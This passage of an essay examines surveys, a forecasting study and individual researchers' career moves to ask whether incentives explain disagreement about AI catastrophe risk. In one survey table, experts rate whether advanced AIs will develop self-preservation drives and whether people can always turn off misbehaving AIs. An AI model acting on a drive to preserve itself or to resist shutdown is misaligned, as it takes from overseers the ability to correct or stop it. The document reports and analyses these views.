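These two percentages limit how much the two beliefs can overlap. Even if everyone who trusted scaling also thought a catastrophe plausible, they would account for only 17 of the 36 percentage points, leaving 19. So at least half of the people who took the danger seriously did not think scaling would be enough, even for language. This is approximate because the figures leave out people who declined to take a side. Bengio held a similar combination of views in 2019.

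Michael and colleagues also measured how closely answers were linked, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two answers are unrelated. They list the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, the weakest of which is 0.28. The pair of questions about scaling and catastrophe is not on the list, so its correlation is between −0.28 and 0.28.

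A correlation of 0.28 would still matter. If everyone had answered yes or no, it would mean that about 66% of those who trusted scaling thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 30% of the rest. With no correlation, both figures would be 36%. The survey therefore rules out a close link between the two beliefs, but not a modest one.

The team then looked for opinions that tend to occur together. The most prominent set, which they called scaling maximalism, included the views that language models understand language and that the field does not focus too much on scale. Fear of catastrophe belonged to another set, which they called deep learning pessimism, and was not among the five main opinions in scaling maximalism. Deep learning pessimism also included the views that most NLP research is of dubious value and that much of the work on explaining models is on the wrong track. Unlike Amodei,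 who feared AI because he expected it to work, some deep learning pessimists may fear it because they think it works badly and that others will rely on it anyway.

Both sets explain only a small part of the variation in the answers. In a contrary result, the 57% of respondents who agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, were somewhat more likely to think a catastrophe plausible. Alarm may be more closely associated with the belief that progress is real than with the stronger belief that existing methods are enough.

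The wording of the question about catastrophe probably affected the result. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the question had compared the catastrophe to something milder than nuclear war. Others objected to describing AI as making decisions, since people choose its data and uses. Women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be pessimistic because AI has already done them disproportionate harm, a reason that has little to do with scaling.

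Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. On average they expected 47% to say that scaling would be enough, but only 17% did, the largest error in the survey. They also underestimated how many thought the field focused too much on scale, guessing 58% when the figure was 72%. Two years after GPT-3, a researcher who doubted scaling could easily have felt outnumbered, even though a large majority shared that doubt.

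### Surveys from 2025

Doubts about scaling were still common in 2025. For a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, 67% of them from universities and 53% from North America according to The Decoder. van der Weij notes that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. In the same survey, 77% said that designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit should come before pursuing AGI directly. So people who doubted scaling often favoured caution, though wanting an acceptable balance of risk and benefit is much weaker than alarm.

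The report came out in March 2025, and AI has since settled long-standing problems in mathematics, so it may overstate today's doubts. Its respondents were also mainly academics, and many of the people who build the largest models work outside academia.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports answers from 111 people, about 10% of those he contacted. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives average agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

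| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
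| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Here the safety researchers had much more trust in existing methods and much more alarm, so the two do go together. But there were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a fellowship for people already working on AI safety. Someone who expects AGI soon and fears it has two reasons to apply for such a fellowship, so selection alone could produce the pattern. The academics and industry researchers differed little on either question.

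The groups were closest on whether machines would develop a drive to preserve themselves. They were furthest apart on whether the risks were overstated and whether people could simply turn a machine off. LeCun's trust in engineers is more about turning machines off than about whether they would develop this drive, so he may be typical of the sceptics on this point. Of all respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own. Field describes the main division as between people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

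Many respondents hardly knew the arguments for alarm. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of other respondents.

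Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worrying about AI could also lead people to read more about its dangers. His experiment gives some evidence on whether reading changes opinions. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, three warning about technology (including one by Russell) and one an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey. Still, the result suggests that one good explanation would not have alarmed most sceptics. LeCun argued with Russell at length without becoming alarmed.

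### Sceptics and worried experts in the same study

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the arguments for much longer. In a tournament in the summer of 2022, experts had given much higher estimates of the danger from AI than generalist forecasters. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger for what it called an adversarial collaboration. It describes the concerned participants as domain experts. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events over months or a few years.

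The two groups spent many hours reading and discussing each other's arguments. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the danger. Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

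The participants expected one of the best short-term cruxes to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. This is partly because a person who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect in advance to move in a particular direction, since the possible increases and decreases balance out. The groups should therefore expect a question to bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely its possible answers are.

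Suppose the concerned group gives some event a 60% chance and would move its forecast from 20% to 22% if the event happened and to 17% if it didn't. The sceptics give the event a 20% chance and would move their forecast from 0.12% to 0.2% if it happened and to 0.1% if it didn't. An observer who averages the two groups' chances for the event, giving it 40%, would expect the concerned group to end up at 19% and the sceptics at 0.14%. The gap would close by about one percentage point. Closing most of it would take a short-term event on which the two groups disagreed much more, or which they both thought revealed much more.

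Participants agreed far more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40% when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, which included a large fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also notes that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that timescale. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how soon things could go wrong, though the broader set of outcomes must explain some of the closer agreement.

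The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information could not explain the disagreement, since so much new information would otherwise have changed people's views more. His reasoning is persuasive for published arguments and evidence, but it applies less clearly to results that companies keep private, which the study did not set out to test. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, presents the work as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration. Most of the sceptics were not deep learning researchers, so their reasons may have differed from those of LeCun, Ng or Pesenti.

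### Access to results and causes of belief

The published survey results do not link respondents' answers to the scaling results they had seen, although that would help to explain the answers. The participants in the 2023 survey who agreed to let Grace and colleagues name them include Bengio and a Jesse Engel, probably the researcher whose plot started the scaling work at Baidu. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can look up what either of them predicted.

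Employment is a rough proxy for access to unpublished results, since people in industry were more likely than academics to have seen them. If those results caused alarm, people in industry should have been more alarmed. Field's industry respondents were slightly less alarmed than academics, and slightly more doubtful that existing methods could produce AGI. Karanam found that existential risk was about as common an answer in industry as in academia. Both comparisons count against unequal access as a general explanation for differences in alarm, but only weakly. Fewer than 20 people in Field's sample worked in industry, and most companies that employ AI researchers have never trained a model on the scale of GPT-3.

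Establishing what caused a belief is harder still. Grace's team drew a new sample for each round, so a change in the average could mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered. The 2019 survey included some respondents from 2016, but comparing their answers cannot separate the effect of a scaling result from the effect of everything else they saw in those three years. Field's experiment with short texts comes closest to isolating a cause, because it assigned the texts at random. Researchers could run a similar experiment in which only one of two groups sees a scaling curve and both answer questions about danger as well as progress. That would test whether seeing the trend makes people more afraid or only makes them expect capable machines sooner.

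## What happened when researchers changed employer or changed their minds

Researchers' jobs and opinions may already match by the time they are surveyed, so a survey can't show which came first. Changes over time are a better test of the incentive explanation, which holds that researchers believed what suited them. If it is right, their views should shift when their salary, their company's interests or their professional standing changes. For example, someone who leaves a company that profits from public calm should become more worried.

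Four different mechanisms can make a person's opinions match their interests, and each predicts something different when that person leaves a job.

| Mechanism | How opinion and interest come to match | What should happen after the person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious interest | The person says what helps the employer, whatever they believe | Public statements change quickly and move closer to private ones |
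| Motivated reasoning | The person sincerely believes what is convenient, after judging unwelcome evidence too harshly | The belief weakens gradually |
| Identity | The belief protects the person's pride in their life's work | Little changes, because the past work is the same |
| Choice of employer | The person already held the view and chose a job to suit it | The view stays the same, and may be the reason for leaving |

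Motivated reasoning can badly distort a conclusion without any obvious lapse. The essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* notes that its measured effects are modest on single tasks but can compound in complex problems. Suppose a researcher gives a claim a 1% chance, then sees ten independent results, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The researcher should now give the claim a 91% chance. A colleague who starts at the same 1% but finds a small fault with every result, and so counts each as only 1.6 times as likely, ends up at 53%.

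None of the cases below is a clean experiment, because the researchers' opinions helped to cause several of the job changes.

### LeCun after Meta

LeCun told colleagues in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). In a post quoted in The Star's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup* (2025), he wrote that his new company would continue his research programme from Meta. He later said that Meta had followed the rest of the industry into language models, "which is not my interest", according to Abdullahi's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*. His view of language models therefore helped cause the move rather than resulting from it.

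His view of the danger did not change. In June 2023, Taylor (2023) reported him as saying that AI would not take over the world or destroy humanity, and he told Forlini much the same in October 2026. If he had been calm only because Meta paid him, he might have become less calm after leaving.

But LeCun's new position gives him similar interests. His company, AMI Labs, was seeking investment at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it launched, according to Smith (2025). Brown University (2026) reported that LeCun called the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS". In June 2026 he warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raised their prices, according to Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. AMI Labs stands to gain if investors agree with him, and strict limits on AI research would probably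 hurt it, as they would Meta. If a self-interested opinion had a 90% chance of surviving such a move and a sincere one 95%, the fact that his opinion survived would favour sincerity by only 1.06 to 1.

LeCun's last years at Meta are more informative, because he advised people interested in human-level AI to abandon generative AI while the company was spending heavily on its own Llama language models. That advice did not serve Meta's interests, so they are a poor explanation for his view about the limits of generative AI. They could still have influenced his view that AI poses no special danger, because Meta let anyone download the Llama models and stood to lose if governments decided that doing so was dangerous.

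According to the trade publication Capacity, LeCun told Axios, "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". This is reasonable advice, but it applies equally to LeCun, a founder who is raising money for an alternative.

### Ng after Baidu

Ng left Baidu in March 2017. He then founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to use the technology, and a fund that starts AI companies. His departure had no known connection with the debate about risk, so his is the closest case here to a clean test of whether changing employer changes a researcher's opinion. He kept his opinion, saying in 2023 that he could not see how AI posed any meaningful risk of extinction.

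Ng certainly knew that some of his colleagues now disagreed. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Bengio had followed Hinton in voicing his anxiety publicly.

By then, his original reason for calm, the narrowness of supervised learning, was much weaker. In December 2023 he described a new test in which he gave GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people were the main cause of them. The model never called the function and instead suggested things like a publicity campaign. This is some evidence that training can give a model ordinary good sense, but it is weak evidence about more capable systems that act on their own for days.

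Ng reached the same conclusion through a new argument. Someone with a strong prior against catastrophe would do that, and so would someone protecting a convenient belief. Ng's businesses also do better when people are enthusiastic about AI, so he has always had a stake in the question. He too has questioned the other side's motives, saying in October 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they wanted regulation that would burden open-source competitors.

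### Hinton became alarmed before he left Google

Hinton worked for Google from 2013 to 2023. When he left, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this would affect Google. He was already alarmed by then, so leaving cannot have caused his change of mind. But his explanation suggests that a job can affect what a person says in public, which makes silence from other company researchers hard to interpret.

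Google's interests had not stopped Hinton from accepting part of the argument for alarm. *The New Yorker* reported in November 2015 that he had told Nick Bostrom he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He also said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, and that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

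Hinton was therefore pessimistic about step 4, the claim that capable systems are dangerous by default, while he worked at Google and scaling was producing its early successes. He did not accept step 3, the claim that such systems will arrive fairly soon. In 2023 he said he had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. His remark about discovery also suggests a motive that has little to do with Google, since a university researcher can enjoy discovery just as much.

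### Bengio changed his mind without changing his job

Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal both before and after he became alarmed, so a change of salary or employer cannot explain his change of mind.

In January 2016, MIT Technology Review introduced an interview with Bengio by saying that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood the state of computer science. In the interview, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), Bengio said that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress so far, which had come from many years of small improvements, "including mundane things like more data and computer power". So he knew about the scaling trend but did not find it remarkable. He thought that machines learned slowly and in very specialised ways, and that the field was "missing something big" because it could not yet make them learn well without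 labels. He wanted researchers to work more on reasoning and pay more attention to the brain. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over, but he agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences.

V_V (2016), in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, took the interview as a sign that Bengio had joined Ng and LeCun as a public sceptic. David Krueger, a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, replied that he had discussed the subject with Bengio several times and that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all moved towards taking it seriously. If Krueger was right, Bengio's public reversal in 2023 followed years of smaller changes, and even the people who stayed calm had shifted their views somewhat.

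In August 2023, Bengio described his change of mind in detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, and understood its argument intellectually. He still thought AI research was on a good course and felt good about his own work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He expected human-level AI in decades or centuries, and thought it would be too different from existing systems for anyone to design safeguards yet.

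When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, and GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better. He thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental apart from using more computing power, longer training and more or better data. This was awkward for him professionally, because he had spent years trying to add deliberate reasoning to neural networks and had argued in his papers that they lacked important ingredients. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years. He read more about safety only after this, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

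Bengio thinks identity had held him back. He writes that people want to see their work as good and find it painful to consider that it might be very destructive. He put this more strongly in an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), where he says he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" so that he could keep doing work he loved.

That testimony is valuable because few people admit to such a thing, but hindsight may have affected it. Someone who has changed sides can easily see the old belief as a weakness of character. Bengio also had ordinary reasons for calm, which he gave at the time in the 2016 interview. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote in 2024 that most AI researchers, including himself, had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away. A person who sincerely expected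 that could leave the problem for later without deceiving himself.

He was presumably as proud of his work in early 2023 as in 2019, so identity alone cannot explain why he changed his mind when he did, though it may explain why he took so long. The evidence about timing had changed, and he could see this without access to private results because ChatGPT was open to everyone.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio became publicly alarmed when OpenAI published its scaling laws and GPT-3 in 2020. Bengio became alarmed only after talking with a later model that had abilities he had thought were decades away, which persuaded him much more than the scaling curves had.

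He now has interests on the alarmed side. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI, and in October 2026 he wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work. These interests cannot have caused his alarm, which came two years before he founded LawZero, but they could make him too hopeful about its approach. Fortune (2026) reported in January that his own research had raised his optimism "by a big margin".

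### Sutskever's doubts about scaling

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that another age of research was beginning. He thought making models 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they could do. He was puzzled that models did so well on tests but had so little effect on the economy, and said they generalised much worse than people. He also said reinforcement learning used a lot of computing power for relatively little learning. He later wrote that scaled-up versions of existing systems would still lack "something important".

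This was a large change, because he had kept telling colleagues in the 2010s that bigger was better. It brought him closer to LeCun's view of existing methods, although he was more optimistic that researchers would soon find what was missing. He told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person might be 5 to 20 years away, and that the whole problem with such AI would be its power.

Sutskever's alarm therefore no longer depended on scaling, if it ever had. A person can reject step 2 for existing methods, expect another method to succeed, and still accept that the result would be dangerous. By contrast, Greg Diamos, who helped discover the scaling trend at Baidu, seems to have trusted scaling without showing any sign of fear.

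Incentives explain his opinion of scaling better than they explain his opinion of danger. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, about a third of what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. It cannot win by having the largest model, so it needs new ideas to matter more than size. His opinion of scaling moved in the direction that suited his new company. But he had also seen five more years of results, and it is hard to separate the influence of that evidence from the influence of the incentive.

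His fear of superintelligence predated the new company. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, reports that in 2023 he told OpenAI's scientists, "we're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". He expected governments to want the technology badly enough to put its inventors in danger, which is different from fearing superintelligence itself. But he said this privately to colleagues, so he was probably not performing for customers or regulators. Later that year he helped remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, which put the company he had co-founded at risk, so conscious self-interest does not explain the decision well.

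### The charge that Amodei exaggerates the danger

In October 2023 LeCun said that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were lobbying for regulation that would leave a few companies in control of AI. While still at Meta, he wrote on Threads that Amodei was a "doomer" who kept working on human-level AI anyway. The Decoder reports that he explained this by saying Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and believed that only he was enlightened enough to have the technology. In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded".

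If Amodei were dishonest rather than deluded, he would not believe his own warnings. LeCun's more recent comments mostly suggest that he does. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "totally into" the ideas of Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy has links to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, but if LeCun is right about him, his beliefs are sincere. LeCun also called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which would make them a strange way for Anthropic to promote its products.

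Others see a commercial motive in warnings about AI. Hong (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AI leaders who talk about doomsday "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Huang put the chance of doomsday at 0%. His opinion is open to the same suspicion, because a slowdown in AI would hurt Nvidia's sales.

Michael I. Jordan is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because he works at a French public research institute. He told Cerf that calls for a slowdown were "theater" from companies that knew they would keep going and wanted total control over how governments regulated them. He also thought that saving humanity would give publicly traded companies a ready-made excuse for missing their targets. Jordan had been criticising the rhetoric around AI since 2019, well before the companies planned to go public.

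The strongest evidence for the charge is that Amodei warns that the most capable AI models could be catastrophic while his company, Anthropic, builds some of them. Bengio, who shares his fear, wrote in his October letter that the heads of the big AI companies do not act like people who believe they have a choice.

The timing is the best evidence against a commercial motive for Amodei's concern about AI risk. He was working on safety at Google in 2016, and in 2017 Jeff Kaufman recorded Amodei's argument linking scaling to risk. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so Amodei cannot have invented the concern to sell its products. He could have exaggerated it later, but his central argument has hardly changed.

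Amodei rejects the accusation that he wants control. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that in a November 2025 television interview he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, including himself, making important decisions, and asked for more regulation. Earlier that year Huang had said Amodei thought AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". Amodei has also said that his father died of an illness that became far more curable a few years later, which is why he resents the suggestion that he wants to hold back progress.

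A request for regulation does not settle the matter, since a company trying to shut out competitors would also ask for it. The details of the rules a company supports are better evidence. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that puts its heaviest duties on AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law burdens Anthropic more than its small competitors, the opposite of what we would expect if LeCun's charge were true. But one law is weak evidence, and a company can support a mild rule to avoid a stricter one.

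Motivated reasoning seems more likely to affect another of Amodei's beliefs, that the world is safer if Anthropic builds the technology too. This belief lets him keep running the company while fearing the technology. Bengio wrote in 2024 that when future risks are very uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution. He adds in his 2026 letter that each American company thinks it must get there first because only it would use the technology morally, a belief that can be true of at most one of them.

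### What employees did when they left

Several people who recently left Anthropic and its competitors stayed alarmed, which suggests that alarm is not mainly a company line. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that humanity may not survive the arrival of machines smarter than any person, and that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building. He says that Evan Hubinger, his former manager, took up the subject nearly ten years ago, well before anyone could profit from language models.

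Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, left Anthropic in September after four months there and almost three years at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning. Because the warning was about their own employer, endorsing it did not obviously serve the company's interests.

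Coxon's case is also one of the few pieces of evidence that private results can make a person more afraid. In a *New York Magazine* interview summarised in Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), he said his work had at first felt like any other mathematical research. He became frightened when he saw what the company expected its next models to be able to do. But many colleagues saw the same forecasts and stayed. Some may have been just as frightened, since Coxon told *Time* that people kept their heads down because they thought the race would happen anyway.

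The magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In Huxiu's summary, they had known about the risks before they joined, and some had joined because of them. They lost trust in the companies' leaders. This fits the choice-of-employer mechanism much better than the idea that their salaries made them afraid.

Jordan is less impressed by such resignations. He told Cerf that the young people who resign know they will attract attention, get to feel virtuous and already have their stock options. Attention is a real reward, even for someone who doesn't notice they are enjoying it. His point about the options is weaker, because anyone who still holds shares loses money if a warning lowers their value. Huxiu also reports that, to keep shares they have already earned, departing staff may have to promise not to criticise the company. That gives them a reason to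 stay quiet, so public warnings may understate how worried employees are.

These researchers still have a stake in their views after they leave. Benton's new employer exists to assess risks from AI, and LeCun's new company exists because he thinks language models will fall short. Both men took jobs that suited what they already believed, and those jobs now give them a reason to keep believing it.
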